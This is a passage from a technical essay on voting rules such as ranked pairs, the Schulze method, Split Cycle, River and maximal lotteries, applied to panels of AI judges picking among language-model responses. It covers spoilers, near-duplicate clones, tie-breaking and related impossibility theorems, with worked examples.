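Without e, the accepted preferences form the chain a, b, c, d. This chain overrides the preference for d over a, and a wins.

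When e enters, c beats e by 17 and e beats b by 15. Those two preferences put c above b, so ranked pairs now skips the preference for b over c. This breaks the chain that kept d below a. Ranked pairs then accepts d over a, and the ranking becomes c, e, d, a, b. Response c wins, although a beats e and no judge has changed how it ranks the original four.

The result has some justification, because c and d both beat a even before e is added. But a won despite those defeats, and its comparison with e gives no new reason to reject a.

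The same proof contains a counterexample for the Schulze method. Responses a, b and c form a cycle in which every margin is 5, and each of them beats d by 1. With only these four responses, a, b and c tie for the win. A fifth response, e, loses to a, b and d and beats c, always by at least 3. Adding e creates a path from d to e to c, and from there around the cycle to a and b, with a strength of at least 3. Every path back to d still has a strength of only 1, so d becomes the sole winner, even though a, b and c each beat d and both a and b beat e.

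The failure doesn't depend on the three-way tie at the start of that example. The version of Holliday and Pacuit's paper published in 2023 gives an example for each method in which all the margins differ. In each example, a is the only winner without b, and a's margin over b is the largest in the field. Once b enters, another response c wins, although a also beats c. In the example for the Schulze method, c even loses to every other response when b is absent. In each example, the other method elects a both before and after b enters.

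Ranked pairs can fail to exclude a spoiler with only four responses. Suppose the preferences, with strengths in parentheses, are d over b (11), b over c (9), a over c (7), c over d (5), d over a (3) and a over b (1). Without b, ranked pairs accepts a over c and c over d, skips d over a because it would complete a cycle, and elects a. With b, it accepts d over b and b over c, so it skips c over d. It can then accept d over a, and it elects d. The Schulze method elects a with or without b.

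If all the margins differ, the Schulze method cannot fail in this way with four responses. Suppose a wins among a, c and d, and also beats the newcomer b. If a is not the Condorcet winner, then a, c and d form a cycle, and the only response that beats a does so by the smallest margin in the cycle. Every path to a ends with that defeat, while a has stronger paths to both c and d. Neither c nor d can rank above a, so b can change the winner only by winning itself.

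Holliday and Pacuit call that last possibility stealing, because the newcomer loses to the old winner head-to-head but replaces it as the winner. For example, suppose the majority preferences, with margins in parentheses, are b over c (11), b over d (9), a over c (7), c over d (5), d over a (3) and a over b (1). Without b, both methods elect a. With b, the Schulze method elects b, because the path from b through d to a has strength 3 and the only path from a to b has strength 1. Ranked pairs still elects a. Holliday and Pacuit prove that ranked pairs never allows stealing when all the margins differ.

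A new response that takes the win from another response is not a spoiler, because it wins. Electing b is also reasonable here, since its only loss is by one vote. But under the Schulze method, a new response can replace the current winner even when a majority of judges prefers the current winner to the new response.

All these examples show what is possible rather than what is common. Holliday and Pacuit give lists of margins and rely on a 1987 theorem by Bernard Debord, which implies that every list of odd margins comes from some set of rankings. The theorem doesn't limit the number of judges, and a margin of 17 requires at least 17.

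### Why equal margins are common

Most panels of AI judges are much smaller than that, so many of their margins are equal. If five judges each choose one response in every comparison, each result is 5 to 0, 4 to 1 or 3 to 2, so the margin is 5, 3 or 1. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so at least ten must share the same margin.

An odd-sized panel needs at least n(n − 1) − 1 judges for all the margins among n responses to differ. That is 5 judges for three responses, 11 for four and 55 for eight. Guarantees that hold only when all margins differ, such as ranked pairs' protection against stealing, therefore rarely apply to small panels.

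Equal margins don't always matter. In the field where four judges put d first, four preferences had a margin of 1, but every order led to the same ranking. In other fields the order decides the winner. Schulze gives an example with five voters, restated here with judges:

| Number of judges | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | a | b |

Response b beats c by 3, a beats b by 1 and c beats a by 1. Ranked pairs accepts b over c first, which leaves a tie between the two preferences with a margin of 1. If it accepts a over b next, a wins with the ranking a, b, c. If it accepts c over a next, b wins with the ranking b, c, a. Under the Schulze method, the strongest paths between a and b have strength 1 in both directions, so the two tie for first place.

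Without c, response a beats b by 3 to 2, so c is a spoiler if the tie-breaking rule picks b and harmless if the rule picks a.

### How tie-breaking affects the guarantees

The simplest way to break ties between equal margins in ranked pairs is to use a fixed priority order over all the possible preferences. The method then gives one ranking after a single pass through the list. For the Schulze method, a fixed order of the responses can decide between tied winners.

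Independence of Smith-dominated alternatives still holds with such an order, because the proof does not require the margins to differ. But the order must not depend on which responses are present. If the system draws a new random order on each run, the winner can change when an outsider is removed, or even when the responses stay the same. The proof that the last response under ranked pairs is never a spoiler also requires a fixed order.

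Schulze suggests breaking ties between equal margins with randomly drawn ballots. Of two tied preferences, the one that the drawn judge shares goes ahead of the one that the judge rejects. In the five-judge example, a judge who ranks a, b, c shares the preference for a over b and rejects c over a, so a wins. If the drawn judge ranks b, c, a, then b wins. The judge who ranks c, a, b shares both preferences, so the system must draw another ballot. Responses a and b each win with probability one half. This method treats all judges equally and all responses equally, but the operator must reuse the same draw when comparing results with and without a response.

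An operator may prefer to see every response that could win. Delemazure describes parallel-universe tie-breaking, which returns every response that wins under at least one way of resolving the ties. With this method, ranked pairs would return a and b in the five-judge example.

This approach can require a lot of computation for ranked pairs, since ten equal margins have 3,628,800 possible orders. Many of them lead to the same ranking, but Markus Brill and Felix Fischer proved in 2012 that deciding whether a given response wins under some order is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Holliday and Pacuit ran into this difficulty in their simulations and tested ranked pairs only with six or seven candidates. The Schulze method finds all its tied winners with the same cubic-time procedure, so an operator who wants the complete list can get it with less computation.

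Returning all the winners doesn't restore the guarantees that require every margin to be different. Holliday and Pacuit give an example with one pair of equal margins, in which ranked pairs returns a and e as winners. After b enters, it returns b and c, although a beats b. Ties also affect how ranked pairs treats clones, which are responses that every judge ranks next to one another.

If judges can call two responses equally good, the way an operator measures the strength of a preference can change which preferences a method overrides, and therefore which response wins. Suppose four of nine judges prefer w to x and the other five see no difference, while six prefer y to z and three prefer z to y. The preference for w over x has the larger margin (4 against 3), but the preference for y over z has more supporters (6 against 4). Schulze's definition allows an operator to measure strength by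 margin or mainly by the number of supporters. These measures always agree when every judge submits a ranking without ties. The choice of measure doesn't affect independence of Smith-dominated alternatives, because that proof depends only on which response wins each comparison.

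## Do the guarantees cover near-duplicate responses?

A language model that answers one prompt several times often repeats itself with small changes of wording, so a response added to a best-of-n set is most likely a near copy of one already there. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method have a separate guarantee for copies, called independence of clones, but it holds in full only if every judge ranks the copies with no other response between them.

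Responses are clones if no judge ranks any other response between them, even if the judges disagree about which clone is best. Tideman proposed independence of clones in 1987, and it has two parts. When we remove one clone and leave at least one other:

- each response outside the group wins if and only if it won before;
- one of the remaining clones wins if and only if some clone won before.

If there are only two clones, the losing one can't be a spoiler, because removing it leaves only the other to win for the group. With three or more, removing a losing clone may still change which of the remaining clones wins.

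Judges that give scores often rate responses as equally good, so the definition of clones must specify whether a clone can tie with a response outside the group. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (2024) mentions a strict version that forbids such ties. Schulze requires only that each judge rank all the clones the same way relative to any given outsider, so a judge may give the clones and an outsider the same score.

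### How copies distort plurality and Borda counts

Suppose five of nine judges prefer response x to response y, and the other four prefer y. Under plurality voting, x wins 5 to 4. Now add x′, a near copy of x that two of the five judges like slightly better. The first-place votes are now 4 for y, 3 for x and 2 for x′, so y wins because x and x′ split the majority's votes.

The Borda count has the opposite fault. It gives a response one point for every response that a judge ranks below it. When x and y are the only responses, x wins by 5 points to 4. If we add y′, which every judge ranks immediately below y, x gets 10 points, y gets 13 and y′ gets 4. Response y now wins because every judge gives it an extra point for ranking above y′.

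In both larger fields, five judges still prefer x and any copy of x to y and any copy of y. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method elect x or x′ in the first field and x in the second.

Schulze describes a 1969 vote in which a newly merged Canadian city chose its name. Opinion polls had shown a majority for "The Lakehead" over "Thunder Bay", but the ballot also offered "Lakehead". Thunder Bay won with 15,870 votes, against 15,302 for Lakehead and 8,377 for The Lakehead. Schulze points out that it is much easier to write several almost identical proposals than to find several almost identical politicians, and a language model can easily generate almost identical responses.

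### Why exact clones do no harm

All clones have the same margin against any given outsider, so in the Schulze method a path through one clone can go through another instead without losing strength. If a path visits several clones, we can cut out everything between the first and the last and treat the group as a single response, which never weakens the path. The number of clones therefore doesn't affect the strength of the strongest paths between outsiders, or between outsiders and the group.

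Ranked pairs also treats clones alike. Suppose a and a′ are clones, and the method skips the preference for a over b because it has already accepted a chain of preferences from b to a. Somewhere in that chain, a response outside the clone group beats one of the clones. It beats the other clone by the same margin, so there is a matching chain from b to a′, and the method skips the preference for a′ over b too.

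This argument requires a tie-breaking rule that treats the clones alike, and a fixed priority order may not. In the five-judge example with tied margins, b beats c by 3, while a beats b and c beats a by 1 each. Suppose the fixed order puts c over a ahead of a over b, so that b wins. We then add a′, which every judge ranks immediately below a. If the order puts a′ over b ahead of the other ties, ranked pairs accepts a over a′, b over c and a′ over b. These form the chain a, a′, b, c, so the method skips c over a, and a wins. The exact clone a′ is therefore a spoiler, because adding it changes the winner from b to a even though a′ itself loses.

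Thomas Zavist and Tideman proved in 1989 that ranked pairs is still not independent of clones when it returns every response that wins under some order. They fixed this by letting one chosen judge's ranking settle all the ties. That judge ranks the clones side by side, so ties involving one clone are settled the same way as ties involving another. The Schulze method's full list of tied winners is independent of clones, but an operator who needs a single winner should also use one judge's ranking to break the final tie.

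*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) notes that a fixed tie-breaking judge has more influence than the others. This would be a serious objection in a public election, but it is easier to accept in a panel of AI judges, where the operator can choose the most accurate judge for the role. That judge must supply a complete ranking, because separate pairwise verdicts could form a cycle.

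### Which clone should win?

Independence of clones concerns only whether the group wins, so a rule could meet it while always picking the worst of the copies. Composition consistency is stronger and also covers the choice within the group. A rule meets it if it always picks the same winner as a two-stage procedure. First, we replace each group of clones with a single response and apply the rule. Then, if a group wins, we apply the rule again to its members alone.

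Berker and colleagues prove that ranked pairs meets this requirement if one fixed judge breaks the ties, and that the Schulze method does not. Adding c′ to the original nine-judge example shows the difference. Every judge ranks c′ next to c, five just below it and four just above, so c beats c′ by 5 to 4.

Ranked pairs accepts c over b, c′ over b and b over a. It then skips a over c and a over c′, accepts c over c′, and elects c. Under the Schulze method, the path c′ → b → a → c has strength 1, the same as the strongest path from c to c′. The two clones therefore tie, and a tie-breaking rule may pick c′ even though a majority prefers c. According to Schulze, a more detailed version of his method, which breaks ties between paths, preserves the clones' own order.

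Which copy is chosen matters little when the copies differ only in style, but it matters more if one contains a mistake that most of the judges noticed.

### When a few judges separate the copies

Judges rarely all rank two copies next to each other, so Delemazure also examines approximate clones. He calls two responses α-deletion clones if at most a share α of the judges rank another response between them, since removing those judges would make the pair exact clones. With five judges, if one separates the pair, α is 0.2.

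His second measure is the average number of responses that a judge ranks between the two. In one of his examples, nine of ten voters rank two candidates next to each other and the tenth puts 98 others between them, so α is only 0.1 but the second measure is 9.8. His negative results hold for both measures.

Full independence of approximate clones has the same two parts as before, and must hold whichever of the two near-clones we remove. Delemazure proves that this is impossible, for any α above 0, under every rule that follows the majority when only two responses remain. The proof uses 2k + 1 judges:

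| Number of judges | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | a | b | c |
| k | c | b | a |
| 1 | a | c | b |

Every judge ranks b and c together, so they are exact clones. Only the last judge separates a and b, so they are approximate clones with α = 1/(2k + 1). There are three possible winners:

- If a wins, removing it should pass the win to its near-clone b. But c beats b by k + 1 to k.
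- If b wins, removing it should pass the win to its clone c. But a beats c by k + 1 to k.
- If c wins, removing it should pass the win to its clone b. But a beats b by k + 1 to k.

The rule fails in every case. Five judges are enough for an example with α = 0.2, and 101 are enough for one with α below 0.01.

The failure is not very alarming for ranked pairs and the Schulze method, since a is the Condorcet winner here and still wins if b or c is removed. The requirement fails only when we remove the winner and expect its near-clone to win instead. Delemazure therefore defines a weak version, which requires that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing the result, except that the win may pass from one of them to the other.

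With four or more responses, ranked pairs and the Schulze method fail even the weak version for every α above 0. Delemazure's counterexample works for any sufficiently large number of judges. With 1,300 of them, only 13 separate a and b, so α is 0.01, and the margins are:

| Preference | Margin |
|---|---|
| a over b | 1,280 |
| b over c | 12 |
| c over a | 8 |
| a over d | 4 |
| d over b | 2 |
| c and d | tied |

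Ranked pairs accepts a over b and b over c, skips c over a, and elects a. Without b, it accepts c over a, and c wins. Without a, response d beats b, b beats c, and d wins. The Schulze method gives the same three results. Removing either near-clone makes a response outside the pair win, and b is a spoiler even though 99% of the judges rank it next to a.

If the number of judges is odd and the Smith set has at most three members, both methods satisfy the weak version for every α, provided that they name a single winner. If one of the near-clones lies outside the Smith set, we can remove it, because responses outside the set don't affect the winner under either method. Otherwise the set consists of the two near-clones, x and y, and a third response z. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. If z wins, we can remove y, which makes z the Condorcet winner. If x or y wins, we can remove x, which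 makes y the Condorcet winner, so the winner is still one of the near-clones.

Large elections often meet the condition, since most sets of votes have a Condorcet winner and the rest usually have a Smith set of three. But the result guarantees only that one of the copies is safe to remove. In the last case, removing y instead would make z win.

### How often near-clones change the result

Delemazure also measured these effects in three collections of real votes. The first contains 48 figure-skating competitions, each with 7 to 9 judges ranking 14 to 30 skaters. In 22 of them (46%), at least one pair of skaters were exact clones. The second contains 2,581 groups of five people, each ranking four statements that an AI system had written to summarize the group's opinions. Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of these, compared with 17.3% when he generated the rankings at random. The third contains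 1,070 Scottish local elections, which had far more voters and no exact clones.

Exact clones are therefore common in panels about as small as those AI developers use, partly because so few judges have to agree. Real agreement also made clones more common than they would be in random rankings, as many groups ranked the statements in almost the same order.

Delemazure treated pairs with α above 0 and at most 0.2 as near-clones. The table reports his results as failure rates. "One or both" means at least one of the two possible removals changed the result in a way that full independence forbids, and "both" means the pair failed even the weak version. The last column gives the share of votes in which removing some losing candidate changed the outcome, whether or not that candidate was a near-clone.

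| Votes | Rule | One or both removals | Both removals | Removing some loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written statements | Ranked pairs | 17% | 4% | 5% |
| | Instant runoff | 15% | 4% | 10% |
| | Borda | 29% | 7% | 22% |
| | Plurality | 27% | 8% | 26% |
| Scottish elections | Ranked pairs | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| | Instant runoff | 6% | 0% | 7% |
| | Borda | 16% | 8% | 16% |
| | Plurality | 16% | 13% | 32% |

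In the skating data, none of the four rules failed for any of the 48 near-clone pairs, probably because most competitions had a clear winner. For exact clones among the AI-written statements, Borda and plurality each failed for 9% of pairs, while ranked pairs and instant runoff failed for none.

Removing a loser changed the ranked pairs outcome in only 5% of the groups, so many of the failures in the 17% must come from removing the winner itself, as in the proof above. The 5% is therefore the more relevant figure for an operator worried about spoilers. Delemazure counted all tied winners, so some of these changes may only have added or removed a tie. He did not test the Schulze method but expects it to behave much like ranked pairs.

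Under all four rules, pairs of AI-written statements were more likely to pass the full test the closer they were to being exact clones, which is encouraging despite the impossibility proof. But humans ranked those statements, and AI judges might separate near copies more or less often than people do.

### Duplicates in preference data

Duplicates also affect the training of reward models. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study the standard way of fitting scores to pairwise comparisons. With the usual penalty on large scores, the fitted model ranks responses by their average win rate against all the responses in the data. This is essentially the Borda count, so duplicates can change the ranking in the same way.

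In their example, 40% of people prefer a to b to c, 30% prefer c to a to b, and 30% prefer b to c to a. Their choices are somewhat random, so a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. If each response's comparison with itself counts as one half, the win rates add up to 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding an exact copy of c raises b's total by 0.64 to 2.14 and a's by 0.45 to 2.04, so b then receives the highest score.

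These preferences form a cycle, and the preference for c over a is the weakest in it. If we applied ranked pairs or the Schulze method to the same win rates, a would win with or without the copy.

Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting the responses instead. They represent each text as a point in space, with similar texts close together, and give each response a weight equal to the share of the space nearer to it than to any other response in the data. Two near copies split what would have been one response's share. In their illustration, responses at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a fourth response close to one of those weighted 0.375, the two have a combined weight of 0.42.

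They prove that this method is robust to approximate clones. For any tolerance, adding a response close enough to an existing one changes no fitted score by more than that tolerance. The proof assumes that people value similar texts similarly and that the data reflect the population's true win rates.

This doesn't contradict Delemazure's impossibility theorem, because a tiny shift in scores can still change the winner. If two responses have almost equal scores, adding a near copy may make even the weighted method put a different response first.

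Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on descriptions of Paris that GPT-4o mini wrote about food, art or romance. The same model played three types of reader with different tastes. One set of 1,000 comparisons used the three topics, and another added descriptions about restaurants, which largely duplicated those about food. Standard training gave romance the highest average score on the first set and art the highest on the second. The weighted method's scores hardly changed. The researchers designed this case to illustrate the problem and warn that it doesn't show how common such duplicates are in practice.

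### Should an operator remove duplicates before judging?

Responses with similar text don't always get similar rankings, and an operator can check only the text before the judges begin. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may match word for word except for the final number, and a judge who checks the number may rank one first and the other last. But two responses with nothing in common are clones if every judge ranks them next to each other.

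It makes sense to remove one of two identical texts, because this saves computation and prevents a noisy judge from placing another response between the copies. Reducing eight responses to six cuts the comparisons made by a panel of five judges from 140 to 75.

Near-identical texts are riskier to remove. The operator might discard the version with the right answer, or the one version that must stay for the positive result on small Smith sets to apply. With plurality or Borda, keeping both is also risky, so the winner may depend on how similar two texts must be before the system merges them. This threshold matters less with ranked pairs and the Schulze method, because exact clones do no harm and near-clones seem to do harm less often. When the budget allows, letting the judges see all the responses that differ in substance is safer.

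If a model reaches the same answer in six of eight attempts, the repetition may be evidence that the answer is correct. A rule that is independent of clones does not use that evidence, so an operator who wants to use it has to count the repeated answers separately.

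## Can another voting rule exclude the remaining spoilers?

Under ranked pairs and the Schulze method, a new response that doesn't win can sometimes displace a winner that beats it head-to-head. Split Cycle, proposed by Holliday and Pacuit, prevents this, but it sometimes returns two or more winners even when all the margins differ. A theorem from 2022 shows that no rule treating all judges alike and all responses alike can both prevent such displacement and always return a single winner when the margins differ. Two other rules protect against spoilers in different ways. Under River, a response that every judge ranks below the same other response has no effect on the result, and maximal lotteries choose the winner at random.

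### How Split Cycle works

Split Cycle takes two steps:

1. In every cycle, find the majority preference with the smallest margin, or all of them if several share it.
2. Discard all these preferences. Each one that remains counts as a defeat, and every undefeated response wins.

The nine-judge example has one cycle, and the smallest margin in that cycle is a's lead of 1 over c. Without that preference, no other response defeats c, so c wins, as it does under ranked pairs and the Schulze method.

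The rule always produces at least one winner. The remaining defeats can't form a cycle, because the rule would already have discarded the smallest defeat in it. So if we start from any defeated response and keep moving to one that defeats it, we never return to the same response, and we eventually reach one that nothing defeats.

Ranked pairs skips a preference only if it conflicts with preferences already accepted, whereas Split Cycle treats each cycle separately. In the 21-judge example, where ranked pairs elects p and the Schulze method elects s, Split Cycle discards q over p, r over s and s over p. That leaves s over q, r over q and p over r, so p and s both win.

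An operator can apply Split Cycle without listing the cycles, which can be very numerous. Split Cycle keeps the preference for x over y exactly when its margin is larger than the strength of the strongest path from y back to x, which is already in the Schulze method's table of path strengths. A Schulze winner is therefore always undefeated under Split Cycle. If x defeats y, the strongest path from x to y is stronger than any path back, so the Schulze method ranks x above y. Holliday and Pacuit prove that ranked pairs also picks an undefeated response. An operator can therefore use either method to break Split Cycle's ties. The winner is the same as under that method alone, but the operator also learns whether other responses were undefeated.

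### Why a winner survives a newcomer that it beats

Split Cycle satisfies stability for winners, which means that if a wins without b, and a majority prefers a to b, then a still wins when b is added. "Wins" here includes sharing the win.

To prove this, we check every response that might defeat a after we add b. Response b can't, because it doesn't beat a. Any other response c that beats a also beat it before we added b. Since a was undefeated then, the preference for c over a must have had the smallest margin in some cycle. Adding b doesn't change that cycle or its margins, so the rule discards the preference again. Nothing defeats a, so a still wins. The same argument works if a and b tie.

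Stability for winners rules out both failures described earlier, in which a newcomer displaces a response that beats it, whether or not the newcomer itself wins. The list of winners can still change, because a newcomer can create new cycles. These cause the rule to discard more preferences, and a response that used to lose may then become undefeated.

The same reasoning helps when a field is too large to judge at once. Suppose an operator splits 15 responses into two batches of eight that share one response, w. If w wins in both batches under Split Cycle, it is also among the winners of the full field, because every preference against w was the smallest in a cycle within its batch. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method don't guarantee this. Split Cycle also shares their main guarantees, independence of Smith-dominated alternatives and independence of clones.

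Split Cycle does not remove the spoiler from the nine-judge example, because a majority prefers b to a. Holliday and Pacuit accept that spoiler for the same reason. They also reject a definition of a spoiler based on vote splitting, in which most voters who prefer b to the eventual winner c also prefer a to c. The nine-judge example fits that definition, since only two judges prefer b to c and both prefer a to c, but Holliday and Pacuit still think c should win. Any rule that names one winner and follows the majority between two responses must allow some spoilers in a cycle. Split Cycle allows only spoilers that a majority prefers to the response that would have won without them.

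### How many more ties?

With three responses, no tied pairs and no equal margins, Split Cycle always has a single winner. With n responses it can have up to n − 2, though such cases are very rare. Holliday and Pacuit estimated the average number of winners for very large electorates, using ten million simulated elections for each number of candidates:

| Candidates | Average number of winners |
|---|---|
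| 4 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.42 |
| 30 | 1.62 |

Each tie adds at least one extra winner, so an average of 1.11 winners means that at most 11% of elections with eight candidates end in a tie. This is a small drawback for best-of-n with eight responses, and the operator can ask another judge or keep either response. The estimates assume enough voters that equal margins are very rare. Small panels will have more ties, but they will under the Schulze method too. In the five-judge example with equal margins, both rules return a and b.

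The Schulze method is more decisive than Split Cycle, but when the two rules give different results, the Schulze method usually violates stability for winners. Holliday and Pacuit simulated elections with four candidates, complete rankings and 10 to 5,001 voters, using four models of how voters' rankings arise. In 89% to 100% of the elections where the two rules returned different sets of winners, depending on the model and the number of voters, the Schulze method violated a slightly stronger version of the condition. This version also protects a winner that ties with the newcomer. These figures don't apply to ranked pairs.

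They also don't mean that the Schulze method fails in nine elections out of ten. In a very large electorate it almost always has one winner, so an average of 1.01 winners for Split Cycle implies that the two rules differ in about 1% of elections with four candidates. Holliday and Pacuit defend the conditional figure by comparing it to a choice between two insurance policies at the same price, where the buyer should compare what they would pay after an accident, however rare accidents are. The analogy is imperfect because Split Cycle has a disadvantage of its own, which is that it produces ties more often. An operator who must return exactly one response has to break those ties somehow, and then loses part of the protection.

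### Why no rule can have both

An earlier example with four responses shows the difficulty. The majority preferences, with margins in parentheses, are d over b (11), b over c (9), a over c (7), c over d (5), d over a (3) and a over b (1).

Without b, the other three form a cycle in which a has the largest victory and the smallest defeat, so ranked pairs, the Schulze method and Split Cycle all elect a. Since a beats b, stability for winners requires a to win when b is added. Without a, the other three form a cycle in which d has the largest victory and the smallest defeat, so all three rules elect d. Since d beats a, stability requires d to win when a is added. Both a and d must therefore win in the full field. Split Cycle elects both, but ranked pairs elects only d and the Schulze method elects only a.

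A rule could try to escape by resolving cycles of three in some other way. Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, prove that this doesn't help. No rule meets all four of these conditions for fields of up to four candidates:

- Anonymity: exchanging two judges' rankings does not change the result.
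- Neutrality: exchanging two responses in every ranking exchanges them in the result.
- Binary expansion consistency: if x wins without y, and x alone wins when only x and y are present, then x still wins when y is added to the larger field. For a rule that decides between two responses by majority, this is the same as stability for winners.
- Quasi-resoluteness: there is exactly one winner whenever no pair is tied and all the margins differ.

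The conditions conflict only when there are at least four candidates, since ranked pairs, the Schulze method and Split Cycle satisfy all of them for up to three. The proof also needs at least 11 voters, because with fewer, the six margins among four candidates can't all differ. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a panel of five judges, but only because the conditions don't require a single winner when margins are equal.

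The first of the proof's two stages considers only rules that depend on margins. The researchers took fields of four candidates whose margins were 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 in some arrangement, and wrote the four conditions as logical constraints on which candidates win in each field. A SAT solver, a program that checks whether such constraints can all hold together, found that they cannot. The researchers also verified an encoding of the problem in the proof checker Lean.

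The second stage extends the result to every rule. Given any rule that meets the conditions, we can build one that depends only on margins. For each set of margins, we choose a standard collection of rankings that produces it and elect whatever the original rule elects from those rankings. If the standard collections treat the candidates symmetrically, the new rule also meets the conditions, but the first stage showed that no rule based only on margins can. The usual way of constructing rankings from margins relies on a fixed order of the candidates, which breaks the symmetry, so the researchers had to devise another.

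Holliday and colleagues also replace quasi-resoluteness with a weaker condition, under which adding a response that loses head-to-head to a current winner never increases the number of winners. A voting rule can satisfy this condition together with anonymity, neutrality, binary expansion consistency and a single winner in every untied contest between two responses for up to five responses but not for six.

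An operator who must have one winner can use Stable Voting, another rule by Holliday and Pacuit, as a compromise. A response has a claim if it would win after the removal of some response that it beats, and Stable Voting always elects a response with a claim if there is one. In the four-response example, both a and d have claims, and Stable Voting elects d. The rule lists every pair of responses (x, y) in which x is undefeated under Split Cycle, from x's largest margin over y to its smallest. It elects x from the first pair in which x would also win, by the same procedure, if y were removed. Its drawback is that moving the winner up in some judges' rankings can make it lose, which never happens under ranked pairs, the Schulze method or Split Cycle.

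Accepting ties also makes it possible to guarantee that a winner never loses because a new judge joins the panel and ranks it first. Split Cycle guarantees this, but ranked pairs and the Schulze method do not. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, proves that no rule can guarantee this if it also always elects a Condorcet winner, never elects a response that loses to all the others, and allows one additional judge to break any tie in favor of any of the tied responses. The same is true for any larger fixed number of additional judges.

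### River and responses that are worse for every judge

Split Cycle keeps a winner in place, but a clearly inferior newcomer can still add another winner beside it. Under ranked pairs, such a newcomer can even change the winner outright. Suppose 13 judges rank four responses as follows:

| Number of judges | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | b | a | c | d |
| 4 | c | d | b | a |
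| 3 | d | b | a | c |
| 2 | b | d | a | c |

Every judge ranks a below b. The majority preferences, with margins in parentheses, are b over a (13), b over c (5), a over c (5), d over a (5), c over d (3) and d over b (1). Ranked pairs accepts the first four, which put d above a and a above c. It therefore skips c over d, accepts d over b, and elects d. If a is removed, ranked pairs accepts b over c and c over d, skips d over b, and elects b. Split Cycle elects both b and d when a is included, but only b when a is removed.

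Such a response is easy to produce. A developer could copy an existing response and insert a mistake that every judge notices, and a language model sampled many times may produce one by accident. In *The River Method*, Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025) give examples in which adding such a response changes the result under ranked pairs, the Schulze method, Split Cycle and Stable Voting. They propose River, a rule that prevents this and that Heitzig first described on a mailing list in 2004.

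River works like ranked pairs with one more reason to skip a preference. It goes through the majority preferences from the largest margin down and accepts each one unless it would close a cycle or its loser has already lost in an accepted preference. Each response except the winner ends up with exactly one accepted defeat. In the 13-judge field, River elects b whether or not a is included.

The proof is short when all the margins differ. Suppose every judge ranks x below y. The preference for y over x has the largest possible margin, so River accepts it first. Now suppose x beats some response z. Any judge who ranks x above z also ranks y above z, so y beats z by more than x does, and River considers y over z earlier. There are three possibilities:

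- River accepts y over z. Then z already has a defeat, and River skips x over z.
- River skips y over z because z already has a defeat. Then it skips x over z for the same reason.
- River skips y over z because a chain of accepted preferences leads from z to y. That chain continues from y to x, so x over z would close a cycle, and River skips it too.

Response x therefore never defeats anything, and deleting it changes nothing else.

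Small panels often have several unanimous preferences, which all have the same margin, so the tie-breaking rule matters. When y over z and x over z have equal margins, the rule must place y over z first. Sorting equal margins by one fixed judge's ranking, first by the winner of each comparison and then by the loser, does this because that judge also ranks y above x. The same sorting makes River independent of clones.

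Like ranked pairs, River is unaffected by responses outside the Smith set. According to Döring, Brill and Heitzig's *The River Voting Method*, a later version of the paper, a computer can also find every response that could win under some way of breaking ties, without the explosive growth in running time that occurs with ranked pairs. But River has a single winner whenever all the margins differ, so by the impossibility theorem it can't satisfy stability for winners. In the four-response example from the previous subsection, it elects a when b is absent and d when b is present, although a beats b.

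River therefore suits an operator who mainly worries about copies degraded deliberately or by accident. But the guarantee may no longer apply if even one judge in 13 ranks the degraded copy above the original, as noisy judges sometimes will.

### Choosing at random

A voting rule can give each response a probability and then draw the winner at random using those probabilities. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) recommends one such rule, maximal lotteries, for comparing AI agents across many tasks, with each task as a voter. Germain Kreweras described maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed them in 1984.

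We can define a maximal lottery through a game in which two players each name a response. The first player gains the margin of their response over the second player's, and the second player loses the same amount. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing a response at random that never loses on average, whatever the opponent names. One always exists, and linear programming can find it quickly. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery picks it with probability 1, so the choice is random only when there isn't one.

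In the nine-judge example, the probabilities are 5/9 for a, 1/9 for b and 3/9 for c. We can check them against each possible opponent:

| Opponent | Average margin of the lottery |
|---|---|
| a | 1/9 × 3 − 3/9 × 1 = 0 |
| b | 3/9 × 5 − 5/9 × 3 = 0 |
| c | 5/9 × 1 − 1/9 × 5 = 0 |

Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The most likely choice is a, although the other rules in this section elect c.

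Removing a response that has zero probability does not change the lottery. The lottery still never loses on average to any remaining response, and it is the only lottery with that property if the number of judges is odd and no judge submits ties. Adding a response also leaves the lottery unchanged if the lottery's average margin against it is at least zero, so an operator can test a new response by calculating that average.

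Response b has a positive probability, and removing it raises a's probability from 5/9 to 1. The draw picks c with probability 1/3, even though a would have won without b. Randomness therefore makes b less certain to act as a spoiler but doesn't rule it out.

Another advantage of maximal lotteries is that if two separate panels produce the same lottery, the combined panel produces it too, because the panels' margins add. No deterministic Condorcet method can fully match this. Maximal lotteries also satisfy composition consistency, the stronger condition on clones.

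The drawback of a random draw is that repeating it can change the winner. In the nine-judge example, two independent draws pick the same response with probability 35/81, or about 43%. A draw picks b with probability 1/9, although seven of the nine judges prefer c to b. This randomness may be tolerable in best-of-n, where the responses are already random samples and the user sees only one. It is hard to justify on a leaderboard or in a safety evaluation, where someone else should be able to reproduce the result. Fixing the random seed makes the draw reproducible, but the winner then depends on an arbitrary number.

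An evaluator can instead publish the probabilities without drawing a response. Lanctot and colleagues use the probabilities to rank responses in groups. They place every response with a positive probability in the top group, remove that group, solve the game again for the rest, and repeat. The resulting ranking is repeatable and shows which responses are in a cycle, but it can leave large ties. In the nine-judge example, the top group contains all three responses, whereas Split Cycle returns only c.

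## How often do AI judges and reward models produce cycles?

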